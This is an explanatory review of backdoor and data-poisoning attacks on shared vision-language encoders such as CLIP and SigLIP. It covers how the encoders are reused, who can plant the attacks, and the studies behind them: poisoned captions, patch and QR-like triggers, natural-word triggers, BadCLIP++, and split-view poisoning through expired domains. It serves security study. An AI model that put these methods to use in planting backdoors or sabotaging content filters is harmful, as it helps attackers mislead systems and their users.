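Classifiers such as the linear probe read image embeddings. So do vision-language models, which have become the best-known use. LLaVA, an open assistant from 2023, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 in its 336-pixel version, and Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, report that its developers kept the encoder frozen throughout training. A frozen encoder is one whose weights stay the same when a developer builds a new system on it. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* follows a recipe of this kind for all 210 of its test models:

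1. A small network, the projector, converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take in alongside words.
2. The first stage of training, on 558,000 examples, changes only the projector.
3. The second stage, on 665,000 examples, changes the projector and the language model.

The encoder's weights never change, so any mistake it makes about an image reaches the language model. But a vision-language model uses more of the encoder's output than a classifier does. Liu and Zhang put the classifier's input, a short embedding, at around 512 numbers, while the detailed features used by a vision-language model can exceed 40,000. An attack that controls the short embedding may therefore have little control over what the vision-language model receives.

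Image generators use the text encoder. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, originally passed the user's prompt through the frozen text encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the resulting embeddings steered the image towards the prompt. This step does not use CLIP's image encoder.

Search needs both encoders. The text encoder embeds a query such as "birthday cake", and the software ranks the stored photo embeddings by their similarity to it. Immich, an app for keeping a photo collection on one's own server, lists the models it offers for its "Smart Search" in a collection called Immich's *CLIP*, with a SigLIP 2 model at the top. Reranking applies the same similarity ranking to a shortlist from another system. OpenAI used CLIP this way with its first image generator, DALL·E, to pick the best of many candidate images for a prompt.

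Some content filters also use the score. The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion runs each finished picture through CLIP's image encoder and compares the embedding with a stored list of embeddings for unwanted concepts. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image. Stable Diffusion relied on CLIP ViT-L/14 both to encode the prompt and to check the finished picture.

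LAION's filter uses the score to select training data. Lin and colleagues point out that this closely ties the models trained on LAION's data to OpenAI's CLIP, although they share no weights with it.

### How concentrated the reuse is

OpenAI never recommended most of these uses. Its *Model Card* for ViT-B/32 describes the model as a research output and puts "any deployed use case" out of scope, commercial or not. The *Model Card* for ViT-L/14 has the same wording. By contrast, Google's model page, *SigLIP 2 So400m*, suggests using the model as the image encoder of a vision-language model.

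Developers mostly get these models by downloading checkpoints, files of trained weights that they can reuse. Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them, shows how often each was downloaded in the past month.

| Checkpoint | Downloads in the past month | Date (2026) | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.7 million | July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.8 million | April | Hugging Face |
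| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 6.4 million | August | OpenAI |
| SigLIP So400m, 384 pixels | 2.1 million | May | Hugging Face |
| SigLIP 2 So400m, variable shape | 932,000 | June | Hugging Face |
| SigLIP 2 So400m, 384 pixels | 802,000 | August | Google |
| LAION CLIP ViT-H/14 | 398,000 | April | Hugging Face |

These download counts are a poor measure of use. The two counts for ViT-L/14 were taken four months apart and differ by a factor of 4.5, which is hard to explain by a change in how many people use a 2021 model. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the platform's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that automated software inflates the counts of older models. For example, one popular program for running language models downloads a small, old model whenever its developers test a change, though hardly anyone uses that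 model.

To correct for this, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and only downloads within a year of a model's creation. CLIP's ViT-L/14 still ranks fourth among all models on the platform, with 2.1% of downloads. The ten most downloaded models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025 include a copy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 in a different file format, which counted as a new model even though its weights were over three years old.

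So reuse is still heavily concentrated on OpenAI's 2021 checkpoints, but the number of working systems can't be inferred from download counts. One download may end up in a product with a million users or in a test that runs every night.

*FineViT* (2026) describes early vision-language models as relying mostly on ready-made encoders such as CLIP. By 2025, developers of open models were obtaining their encoders in several ways. Google's Gemma 3 keeps a SigLIP encoder frozen. Alibaba trained a new encoder from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL, but for Qwen3-VL it started from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further. The makers of closed models mostly don't disclose which encoder they use or whether they trained it themselves, so outsiders can't tell how many of the most widely used assistants a flaw in a public encoder would affect.

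### What makes a shared encoder risky

An attacker who plants a flaw in a shared encoder doesn't have to break into each system that uses it, or even know the system exists. Developers can also build on models that others have already adapted. For language models, *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 90.1% of 109,211 models on Hugging Face to 161 original ones. Of the models that others had built on, 42.8% were themselves fine-tuned from an earlier model, so a developer may be two or three steps away from whoever ran the original training.

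That developer usually has no way to inspect the training. OpenAI states in both model cards that it will not release CLIP's dataset. In March 2025, the Hugging Face page for the 336-pixel version used in LLaVA, *clip-vit-large-patch14-336*, was an automatically generated form that gave the training data as "an unknown dataset" and left the description blank. On Hugging Face as a whole, Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The model's weights, which are several hundred million numbers, don't show which examples produced them either.

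Repairing a flaw is also harder than in ordinary software. If OpenAI found a fault in ViT-L/14 and published a corrected checkpoint, programs that download the file afresh by name would get the new version (they would get a sabotaged one just as readily). Copies elsewhere would not change. *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* is one such copy, redistributed by a third party for an image-analysis library. The library checks the downloaded file's digital fingerprint, which guards against later tampering but not against a fault in the original. openEuler's *Model Card for SigLIP2 SO400M Patch14-384 (IB-Robot)* similarly offers a copy of the SigLIP 2 weights, along with a version converted for Huawei's Ascend chips, for a robot project. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of either copy, so even their publishers may not know whom to warn.

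Developers who do hear of the fix still have to adapt their systems to the new encoder. A photo search tool has to recompute every stored embedding, because embeddings from two different encoders aren't comparable. A vision-language model's projector and language model have adapted to the old encoder's output and may need retraining. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes it as prohibitively expensive to train and evaluate each pairing of encoder and language model separately when there are many to compare. A small team may keep the old encoder to avoid even one more round of training and evaluation.

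### What weakens inheritance

A flaw in an encoder may affect only some of the systems built on it. Xiang and colleagues show that the same tampered checkpoint can be dangerous in one system and harmless in another, depending on which of its outputs the system uses. Developers also change or replace encoders, usually for reasons unrelated to security.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. The models in *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026), which work with photographs of the back of the eye, started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and were trained on 50 passes through the new data. This changes the weights and may weaken a hidden flaw, but it doesn't reliably remove one, because fine-tuning corrects behaviour on the images it uses, and those are unlikely to include the pattern that triggers a backdoor.

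Replacing the encoder removes all the old weights, and it has become easier as groups publish alternatives. *OpenVision 2* (2025) describes how the first OpenVision trained CLIP-style encoders entirely on public data, which others can examine. Training on small images first and only briefly at full size kept the compute manageable. The encoders reportedly rival CLIP and SigLIP when used in a vision-language model.

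An encoder that replaces CLIP can still depend on it through training. MiniGPT, another early assistant, uses an encoder from the EVA family, and *FineViT* explains that EVA-CLIP's training includes predicting a finished CLIP model's features from partly hidden images. OpenVision was trained on captions written by a version of LLaVA, which normally uses CLIP to encode images. If CLIP consistently misreads something, the new encoder could learn the same error in either of these ways. A backdoor would be less likely to transfer, because the trigger would have to appear during the new encoder's own training.

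Developers can also train a model on images and text together from the start, instead of attaching a finished encoder to a finished language model. They call this approach natively multimodal. Some of these models turn an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed table and treat the codes like words. If the developers also train the component that produces the codes, the model doesn't use an outside encoder. But a model described as natively multimodal can still build on an existing encoder. Meta uses the term for Llama 4, whose image encoder builds on MetaCLIP.

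To assess a particular product, it helps to know which checkpoint it started from, which encoder output it uses and how much training came afterwards, but product pages rarely give all three.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Suppose an online marketplace bans ivory. Its filter runs every listing photo through a frozen public encoder and compares the photo's embedding with the embeddings of two captions, "an ivory carving" and "a plastic figurine". A seller wants the filter to classify an ivory carving as plastic.

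Targeted poisoning means adding training examples so that the model later produces a chosen error on one chosen input. The seller posts pictures of one carving on the web with captions about plastic figurines, and a developer collects them along with hundreds of millions of other image-text pairs. If the attack works, the trained encoder places the listing photo of that carving close to the words "a plastic figurine". The seller doesn't need to alter the photo, and the filter still catches other carvings.

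A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the trigger might be a small yellow sticker. The encoder would normally recognise ivory correctly but would read any carving with a visible sticker as plastic. If the system takes text from users, a trigger can also be a word. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training pairs or by changing the weights of a finished encoder.

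The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. If the seller gets 400 pairs into a dataset of 400 million, the rate is 0.0001%, or one in a million. The rate and the number of pairs both matter, because a rate that sounds negligible may still mean hundreds of examples that all train the model to do the same thing.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model misread it. In this case the seller leaves the encoder alone and adds a faint pattern to the listing photo that moves its embedding towards "a plastic figurine". Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, write the limit on such a change as

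$$
\|x-x'\|_\infty<\epsilon
$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and the left side the largest change to any single colour value. They set $\epsilon$ to 12/255, so no value moves by more than 12 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation is universal if the same pattern works on many different images. The seller could then reuse it for every listing.

Triggers and perturbations can look alike. Liu and Zhang, for example, use a nearly invisible pattern as their trigger. But a trigger works only if someone has tampered with the encoder's training data or weights, while a perturbation requires no tampering.

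The attack success rate is how often an attack has its intended effect, which each paper defines differently. For the marketplace, it could be the share of stickered carvings that pass the filter. For search, Xiang and colleagues count how often the attacker's chosen result ranks first or in the top five. The rate also has to be compared with how often the same result occurs without an attack. In their test with ten classes, an untampered encoder already gave the attacker's chosen label to about 10% of the images, so a reported rate of 12% would be almost no evidence that the attack worked.

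### Three positions an attacker can hold

An attacker can control the images and text on some web pages, for example by owning a site, uploading captioned pictures to one, or taking over an abandoned web address. They don't control whether a crawler visits the page, whether the image-text pairs survive filtering, what else is in the dataset or how the developer trains the encoder. They also can't affect an encoder whose training is already finished. But they need no access to anyone's computers and no special resources, and a single page can end up in several datasets.

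Someone who publishes a checkpoint has far more control over the encoder. They can take a clean public encoder, retrain it with a loss they designed and upload the result. Liu and Zhang assume that this attacker has the original weights and some images, which need not resemble the original training data, but knows nothing about the systems that will use the encoder. The publisher can't choose those systems' classes, prompts or language model, and can't stop a developer from fine-tuning the encoder. The encoder must also perform normally on ordinary images, or users will notice and choose another.

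The publisher's main difficulty is getting people to download the file. Longpre and colleagues describe a fast-growing group of intermediaries who compress, convert and repackage other people's models. Most do so for honest reasons. Many developers now routinely get weights from someone other than the original maker, and a tampered copy of a well-known encoder would look much like the other copies.

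The third attacker only supplies an input, such as a listing photo, a search query or an image in a chat. They control neither the training data nor the weights, and often can't see how the system processes what they send. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the victim model's architecture and weights from attackers who don't. Those who don't can send many queries and study the outputs, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the victim. Reuse helps this attacker considerably. If a private product contains a frozen public encoder, the attacker can download the same encoder and work on it undisturbed, knowing everything about the part of the product that processes images. The attack may work even if the attacker guesses the wrong encoder, since some perturbations fool encoders that the attacker never had.

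An attacker can hold more than one of these positions, and a backdoor usually requires it. An attacker who plants a backdoor through web pages or a published checkpoint gains nothing until a system that uses the encoder receives an image or text with the trigger. The ivory seller can arrange that easily, because sellers upload their own photos. If a system reads only pictures from its owner's cameras, the attacker would have to physically put the trigger in front of one. Targeted poisoning doesn't need this second step if the system will receive the chosen photo anyway.

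## How a few poisoned pairs change an encoder

An attacker can poison an ordinary image classifier by giving a training photograph the wrong label. Because the label is fixed, the network can lower its loss on that example only by changing how it processes the photograph. A contrastive model trains the caption encoder too, so it can also lower its loss by changing the caption's embedding. An ivory seller who posts photos of a carving with captions about plastic figurines therefore can't be sure that training will change the carving's embedding. Even if it does, whether a filter misclassifies the photo depends on class descriptions that someone else writes later.

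Carlini and Terzis (2021) describe *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* as the first study to test poisoning under these conditions. Their attacker can only add image-text pairs to the training data.

### Two ways to lower the loss

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one photo of a cat as a basketball, and pairs the photo with a caption about a child playing with a basketball. Training can lower the loss by changing the image encoder so that the photo's embedding moves towards the caption's, changing the text encoder so that the caption's embedding moves towards the photo's, or changing both. Carlini and Terzis point out that only the first outcome helps this attacker. If only the caption's embedding moves, the photo's embedding stays near those of other cat photos, and a classifier that uses a different sentence for basketballs still labels the photo correctly.

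The contrastive loss pulls on both encoders at once. Leaving aside the scaling to length 1, the image's half of the loss moves the photo's embedding in the direction

$$
\frac{1}{\tau}\left(y-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\,y_j\right)
$$

where $y$ is the embedding of the photo's own caption, $y_j$ the embedding of the $j$-th caption in the batch, and $p_j$ the probability that the model currently gives that caption. If the model already gives the right caption a probability of 0.99, the two terms nearly cancel and the pair has little effect. A false caption starts with a probability near zero, so its pull is roughly a hundred times as strong. That helps to explain how a handful of pairs can matter among millions. Once the model has learned most of the ordinary pairs, the false ones are among those it gets most wrong.

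The other half of the loss pulls the caption towards the photo in the same way. Carlini and Terzis make the photo's embedding move more than the captions' by pairing one photo with many different captions about basketball. Moving the photo's embedding once brings it closer to all of them, whereas the text encoder would have to move each caption separately. The captions also share words with ordinary captions of basketball pictures, and those ordinary pairs hold the text embeddings in place.

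Varied captions also help the attacker match class descriptions they don't know in advance. Suppose that any two sentences about basketballs have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a photo's embedding exactly matches that of one sentence, its similarity to a sentence the attacker didn't foresee is also 0.5. If the photo's embedding is at the center of three such sentences, that similarity rises to 0.61, and with 35 sentences it reaches 0.70. The limit is 0.71, so further captions add almost nothing.

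Carlini and Terzis collected their captions in two ways. In the simpler one, they took every caption in the training data that contained the class name, including misleading ones, such as a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a house. In the other, they used OpenAI's 80 templates, which assumes that the attacker can guess how people will use the model.

Poisoning also changes the text encoder. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), Yang, He and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on poisoned pairs and found that the image embeddings moved further from those of a clean model than the text embeddings did. They then froze one encoder at a time. Training only the image encoder raised the best rank that a target image reached in search results, while training only the text encoder more often put a target image in the top few places. Either encoder can therefore learn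 a poisoned association, at least in fine-tuning, though varied captions make the image encoder easier to poison.

### Poisoning one photograph

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and on 15 million pairs from the Flickr collection YFCC. Each model trained for 30 epochs with a batch size of 1,024. For each attack, they picked a random photo from outside the training set and a random class from ImageNet's 1,000, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to the training data. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 32 separately trained models that assigned the photo to that class.

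Three poisoned pairs among 3 million gave a 40% success rate. The poisoned photo appears about 90 times in such a run, which lasts about 88,000 training steps. Carlini's earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which only some training images have labels, needed a poisoning rate a thousand times higher. With 15 poisoned pairs among YFCC's 15 million, the success rate was 20%. Both success rates are rough estimates from 32 models, with standard errors of nearly nine and about seven percentage points respectively.

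None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who runs the usual benchmarks would see nothing wrong. Using a linear probe trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs didn't help either, because it misclassified the chosen photo in the same cases as the zero-shot classifier.

Carlini and Terzis attribute the result to overfitting. Models fit the examples they trained on more closely than new ones, and the gap is larger for contrastive models than for supervised ones. No other pair in the data contains the poisoned photo, so nothing directly contradicts its captions. But relying on overfitting also limits the attack. They tested the same photograph they had planted, so their 40% result doesn't estimate how well the attack would work with a new photograph of the same object. The ivory seller would have to list the carving with a picture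 that was already in the training data, or one very close to it.

### A patch that works on any image

To create a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis paired many photos, instead of one, with various captions about the target class, and put the same small checkerboard patch on each photo. The patch was the only thing the photos had in common. With 300 such pairs among 3 million (0.01%), a zero-shot classifier gave images with the patch the attacker's label about half the time. The backdoor needed a hundred times as many pairs as the attack on a single photo, but it works on pictures the model has never seen.

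Measuring this took 32 models for every poisoning rate, and each model took about 100 hours of processor time. To compare more settings, Carlini and Terzis introduced the backdoor z-score, which measures how closely images with the patch cluster together:

$$
z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[f(u\oplus b)\cdot f(v\oplus b)\right]-\operatorname{mean}\left[f(u)\cdot f(v)\right]}{\operatorname{sd}\left[f(u)\cdot f(v)\right]}
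$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two random images, $u\oplus b$ is the first image with the patch $b$ on it, and $f$ is the image encoder. The abbreviation sd stands for the standard deviation. In their model, two unrelated images had a similarity of about 0.1. With the patch on both, it rose to 0.78, five standard deviations higher. (Their printed definition divides by the variance, which would give a score of about 37 here, so they evidently used the standard deviation.)

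The score varies less from run to run than the success rate, so eight models per setting were enough. But it measures the attack's success only indirectly. A high score means that the model gives similar embeddings to all images with the patch, and Carlini and Terzis found that images with similar embeddings usually get the same label, but that label may not be the one the attacker wanted.

With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch fixed in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave almost zero. Carlini and Terzis had expected this, since a fixed position is easier to learn. Above 300 pairs, random placement worked better, because extra pairs with a fixed patch hardly helped while extra pairs with randomly placed patches made the backdoor much stronger. The backdoor then worked wherever the patch appeared in a new image. Presumably the model needs a certain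 number of examples before it learns to recognise the patch itself rather than just a pattern in one corner.

**Patch size.** The images were 224 pixels wide. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, 4 by 4 began to work, and 16 by 16, which covers half a percent of the image, worked significantly better. Larger patches did no better, and 32 by 32 may have been slightly worse.

Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The encoders that developers reuse today are more than ten times larger than the 30-million-parameter models. If the trend continues, their size makes them easier to backdoor.

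The attack on a single photo fooled both linear probes and zero-shot classifiers, but the patch sometimes fooled only the zero-shot classifier. Carlini and Terzis did not explain why. A likely reason is that the poisoned captions pull the embeddings of patched images towards text embeddings, which a probe doesn't use. For the patch to fool a probe, the embeddings of patched images have to end up near those of real images of the target class.

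### Does the count or the share matter?

A larger dataset is harder to poison if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker must supply more pairs, but not if it needs a fixed number. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping the number of poisoned pairs constant and shrinking the dataset from 3 million pairs to as few as 50,000. The table shows how the poisoned share changed and where the z-score dropped.

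| Pairs in the dataset | 300 poisoned pairs | Backdoor | 75 poisoned pairs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6% | Full strength | 0.15% | Full strength |
| 1 million | 0.03% | Full strength | 0.0075% | Full strength |
| 2 million | 0.015% | Full strength | 0.0038% | Weaker |
| 3 million | 0.01% | Full strength | 0.0025% | Weaker |

Carlini and Terzis conclude that once an attacker has inserted enough poisoned pairs, enlarging the dataset does not weaken the attack. The row for the 50,000-pair dataset does show that a poisoned share sixty times larger does not strengthen the backdoor. But 300 poisoned pairs never made up less than 0.01% of the data, and 75 remained effective until they fell below 0.0075%. The results would be the same if the attack needed a share of around 0.0075%. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset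 of 10 million or more.

At web scale, it matters greatly whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number. A share of 0.0075% is 30,000 pairs in a dataset of 400 million and about 440,000 in one the size of LAION-5B, but if only the number counts, the attacker would need just 300 pairs in either. The attack on single photos worked half as well with 15 pairs in 15 million as with 3 pairs in 3 million, although the share was the same and the number was five times as large. This is evidence against number alone determining success, but it isn't conclusive, because the two datasets differ in more than size and, with 32 models per estimate, the gap could be partly chance.

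Web-scale training can also differ from these experiments in batch size and in how often each pair is repeated. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024, a small fraction of the size OpenAI used for CLIP. They trained their models on each poisoned pair 30 times. OpenAI repeated its data about as often, but Google DeepMind used each pair only once in its run on 100 billion pairs. An attacker who needs a certain number of exposures would need many more poisoned pairs in a run like that.

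The small-scale results show that a few hundred poisoned pairs among 3 million can plant a backdoor, but not that a few hundred would be enough among billions. Researchers have since tested poisoning on LAION-400M with an attacker who controls only the images. For language models, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, but those models are trained with a different objective.

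### Poison in the captions

An attacker who controls web pages can choose the captions as freely as the pictures. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) look for captions that poison more effectively than those found by keyword search. They start from the problem that a caption from the target class often describes a setting that has little to do with the class, as with the basketball hoop on the house. That part of the text pulls the photo's embedding away from the target class.

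The attack's first step separates the setting from the object. Software removes a few words at a time from a caption and looks for the remainder that still fits the picture but is furthest from the class name. It then ranks captions by how close that remainder is to the class, so a boat caption that mentions a harbour should rank above one that mentions a birthday. The second step generates new captions from the best ones, because more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 usable captions in a collection of a million pairs. Both steps use OpenAI's public ViT-B/32, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model under attack.

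Yao and colleagues trained that model on a million pairs from either Conceptual Captions or YFCC. They chose 24 photographs, gave each a random wrong class and added 35 poisoned captions per photograph. The attack success rate, the share of photographs that end up in the wrong class, was 95.8% on Conceptual Captions, compared with 62.5% for the captions of Yang and his team. On YFCC, it was 91.7%, compared with 66.7%.

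With 24 photographs, those percentages mean 23 successes against 15, and 22 against 16. The advantage over the older method looks real, but the test can't separate the contributions of the two steps. Leaving out one step still gave 20 successes and leaving out the other gave 21, and the paper's text and table differ on which was which. Clean accuracy dropped slightly on Conceptual Captions, from 33.4% to 32.2%. On YFCC, where the model was already weak, it dropped by almost a fifth, from 11.0% to 9.0%.

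Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors that respond to text. They took pictures of boats, paired them with captions about other things, and added the same trigger to each caption. This reverses the patch attack, because the captions have only the trigger in common and the text encoder has to learn to place it near pictures of boats. They tested two triggers, a rare two-letter string and a polite request for good results. The table shows how often a search query with the trigger returned a boat as its first result. Without an attack, this happened in 0.4% of cases.

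| Training data | Trigger | Ordinary captions | Selected and generated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Rare string | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Conceptual Captions | Sentence | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| YFCC | Rare string | 50.5% | 70.6% |
| YFCC | Sentence | 67.0% | 79.1% |

The rare-string attack used 20 pictures with five captions each, or 100 pairs in a million. Even ordinary captions with a trigger therefore worked well at 0.01%, the rate that Carlini and Terzis had needed for their patch. The poisoned captions were more predictable to a language model than the original web texts, so a filter for clumsy or garbled writing would tend to discard the genuine captions first.

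### Ordinary words as triggers

Nobody types a rare trigger string by accident, so the attacker has to send the query. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, use common words such as "flower" and "red" instead, so ordinary users set off the backdoor. Their attacker has more access than someone who publishes web pages, including to the fine-tuning data and process. They give the example of a merchant who trains a product search tool and wants it to favour certain goods.

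The main test uses composed image search, in which a user supplies a picture and a sentence describing how the result should differ. The attacker wants every request containing the trigger word to return the same picture of Hello Kitty. Zhang and colleagues tried four poisoning methods on two datasets. CIRR has 28,225 training examples, 116 of which contain the word "flower". FashionIQ has 18,000, and 1,532 of them contain "red".

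| What the attacker does | Poisoned share of examples with the word | CIRR, target in top 5 | FashionIQ, target in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels all examples with the word | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Relabels some of them | 60% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Leaves them alone and adds altered copies of other examples | 38% | 56.6% | 32.9% |
| Leaves them alone and adds machine-written texts | 38% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

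The second, third and fourth rows use the same number of poisoned examples, 70 on CIRR and 919 on FashionIQ, so the number alone can't explain the differences. The model learns from each clean example with the word "flower" that flowers have nothing to do with Hello Kitty, and the backdoor weakens as those examples become more common. First-place results show the same pattern. On CIRR, relabelling all 116 examples put the target first in 98.6% of requests, compared with 44.3% when 70 of them were relabelled.

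Only clean data that contains the trigger may dilute a backdoor, which bears on whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data matters. A checkerboard patch or a nonsense string hardly occurs in ordinary pairs, so adding a billion ordinary pairs might do little to weaken a backdoor that uses one. A common word occurs in many captions, and an attacker who can only publish pages can't relabel those. If this is right, natural-word triggers are a danger mainly in small fine-tuning sets, and the case that a fixed number of poisoned pairs is enough is strongest for unusual triggers. None of these experiments tested either claim at web scale.

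The fourth row shows that the quality of the poisoned texts matters as well. A chatbot wrote the texts in that row, told only to include the word and keep to a certain length, and they bore no relation to the pictures. Yao and colleagues had good results with generated captions, but theirs were based on the image and the target class.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the backdoor's strength by adding adversarial perturbations to the poisoned images during fine-tuning, and the results confirm that both encoders contribute to it. When a perturbation made the image less useful for predicting the target, the model relied more on the words. The training signal to the text encoder grew in 99.1% of poisoned examples, by a factor of 2.9 on average, and the backdoor became stronger. Perturbations in the opposite direction made the image so informative that the model barely relied on the trigger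 word, and the rate at which the target appeared in the top ten results on CIRR fell from 100% to 5.2%. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor. Five passes cut its top-five success rate from 100% to about 10%, or to just over 60% if the attacker had used the strengthening perturbations.

In a third test, on medical images, the attacker changed 10 of 4,919 training questions, and the model then gave the attacker's answer to 99.6% of questions containing the word "gray". Zhang and colleagues had expanded the roughly 20 such questions in the original test set to 312 by rewording them, so this figure rests on less evidence than it seems to.

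### Poisoning a fine-tuning set with BadCLIP++

A photograph of a dog with a caption about a banana is easy to spot for anyone who compares the two. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, try to make poisoned pairs less conspicuous and the backdoor harder to remove. They describe one version in which the attacker only changes the data and another in which the attacker also controls the training. The first version has three parts:

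1. The caption keeps its original words and gains a phrase about the target, a banana.
2. The trigger looks like a small QR code, which people are used to seeing in photographs. The attacker computes its pattern on the public CLIP model beforehand, so that images with the code cluster tightly and lie close to real pictures of bananas.
3. The attacker picks the pairs to alter so that the average embedding of their mixed captions is as close as possible to the embedding of the target.

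Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of which they had altered. Their attack success rate is how often the model classifies images with the trigger as bananas. They started with their earlier attack, BadCLIP, and added one part at a time.

| Version | Success rate on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BadCLIP, with captions replaced entirely | 98.8% |
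| Mixed captions | 63.2% |
| Plus a trigger close to real bananas | 84.3% |
| Plus tighter clustering | 91.8% |
| Plus selection of pairs | 98.9% |
| Plus control of the training | 99.99% |

The drop to 63.2% is expected, because half of a mixed caption still describes the original picture and so pulls the image less strongly towards bananas. The other parts of the attack make up for the loss, and the attacker ends up about where BadCLIP began, but with less suspicious captions. Clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 58.8%. Controlling the training adds only about one point, so the data alone accounts for nearly all of the attack's success as long as nobody tries to remove the backdoor.

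BadNets, a far simpler attack with a fixed patch, reached 97.0% in the same set-up, but a linear probe on ImageNet gave the attacker's label to only 0.2% of images with its patch. This is an extreme case of what Carlini and Terzis had noticed. Liang and colleagues also tested whether their poisoned pairs depend on one architecture, using pairs prepared with the ResNet-50 to poison other models without controlling the training. Linear probes on CLIP's ViT-B/32 gave the attacker's label to 98.7% of images with the trigger, compared with 0.05% for BadNets. Since the QR-like pattern is designed to target real pictures of bananas as well as the word, these results fit the explanation that a probe responds only when the trigger moves an image close to real images of the class.

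Success rates from different papers shouldn't be ranked together, because they can measure different things. All three later studies tested the method of Yang and his team for comparison. Yao and colleagues reported a success rate of 62.5%, the share of photographs that were misclassified. Zhang and colleagues reported 18.8%, the share of searches that returned the target first. Liang and colleagues reported 2.9% for images with a visual trigger, which the method was never meant to use.

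BadCLIP++ alters 1,500 pairs, or 0.3% of the data, which is thirty times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's patch experiment. The same share of OpenAI's 400 million pairs would be 1.2 million. The attacker also chooses which pairs of an existing dataset to alter, which someone who only publishes web pages can't do. A developer who fine-tunes a public encoder on half a million pairs from a third party is much more exposed, because whoever assembled that dataset has all the access the attack requires.

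## How altered images enter a dataset made of web links

The experiments described so far start with poisoned pairs already in the training data. Someone who publishes a new web page can't count on this, because a crawler may miss the page or a filter may drop the pair. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around both problems. Large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domain names in those addresses are for sale. Whoever buys one controls which images later users of the dataset download from it.

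### Why the datasets contain no images

LAION publishes tables of image addresses, captions and scores, and each user runs a program to download the images. One reason is the amount of storage the images need. According to the PyPI page for *img2dataset*, the most popular of these programs, the 5.8 billion images of LAION-5B take up 240 terabytes and took ten machines a week to download.

Curators also publish only links for privacy and copyright reasons, since this way they don't distribute anyone's pictures. After the discovery of unlawful images behind its links, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION developer replied that the website hosting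 them was responsible. DataComp's pool is also a table, and its licence covers the table but not the images.

The curators and a later user can therefore see different pictures for the same row. The caption dates from when Common Crawl archived the page, which for DataComp was between 2014 and 2022, while the image is whatever the website sends on the day of the download. LAION's similarity test would probably reject a photo of a cat with a caption about apples, but LAION ran that test on its own downloads, so an image swapped in later goes unchecked unless the user repeats the test. Split-view poisoning means changing what an address serves after a dataset has listed it, so that later downloaders get different content.

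### Domain names for sale

Registrants pay for domain names by the year, and if they stop, anyone else can register the name and answer requests for every old address under it. Criminals have long bought lapsed names to exploit remaining trust in them, for example by serving malware from the former address of a popular script. Someone who buys a lapsed domain that a dataset links to can serve altered images without knowing who will download them or when, because every later request for those links goes to the buyer's server. But the buyer can't change the captions, add rows to the table, or affect anyone who already has the images.

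In May and again in August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, once from each of two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale from registrars, left out those held by resellers, and sorted the rest by images per dollar. The table gives the results for some of the datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are lower bounds.

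| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (celebrity faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | Not given |
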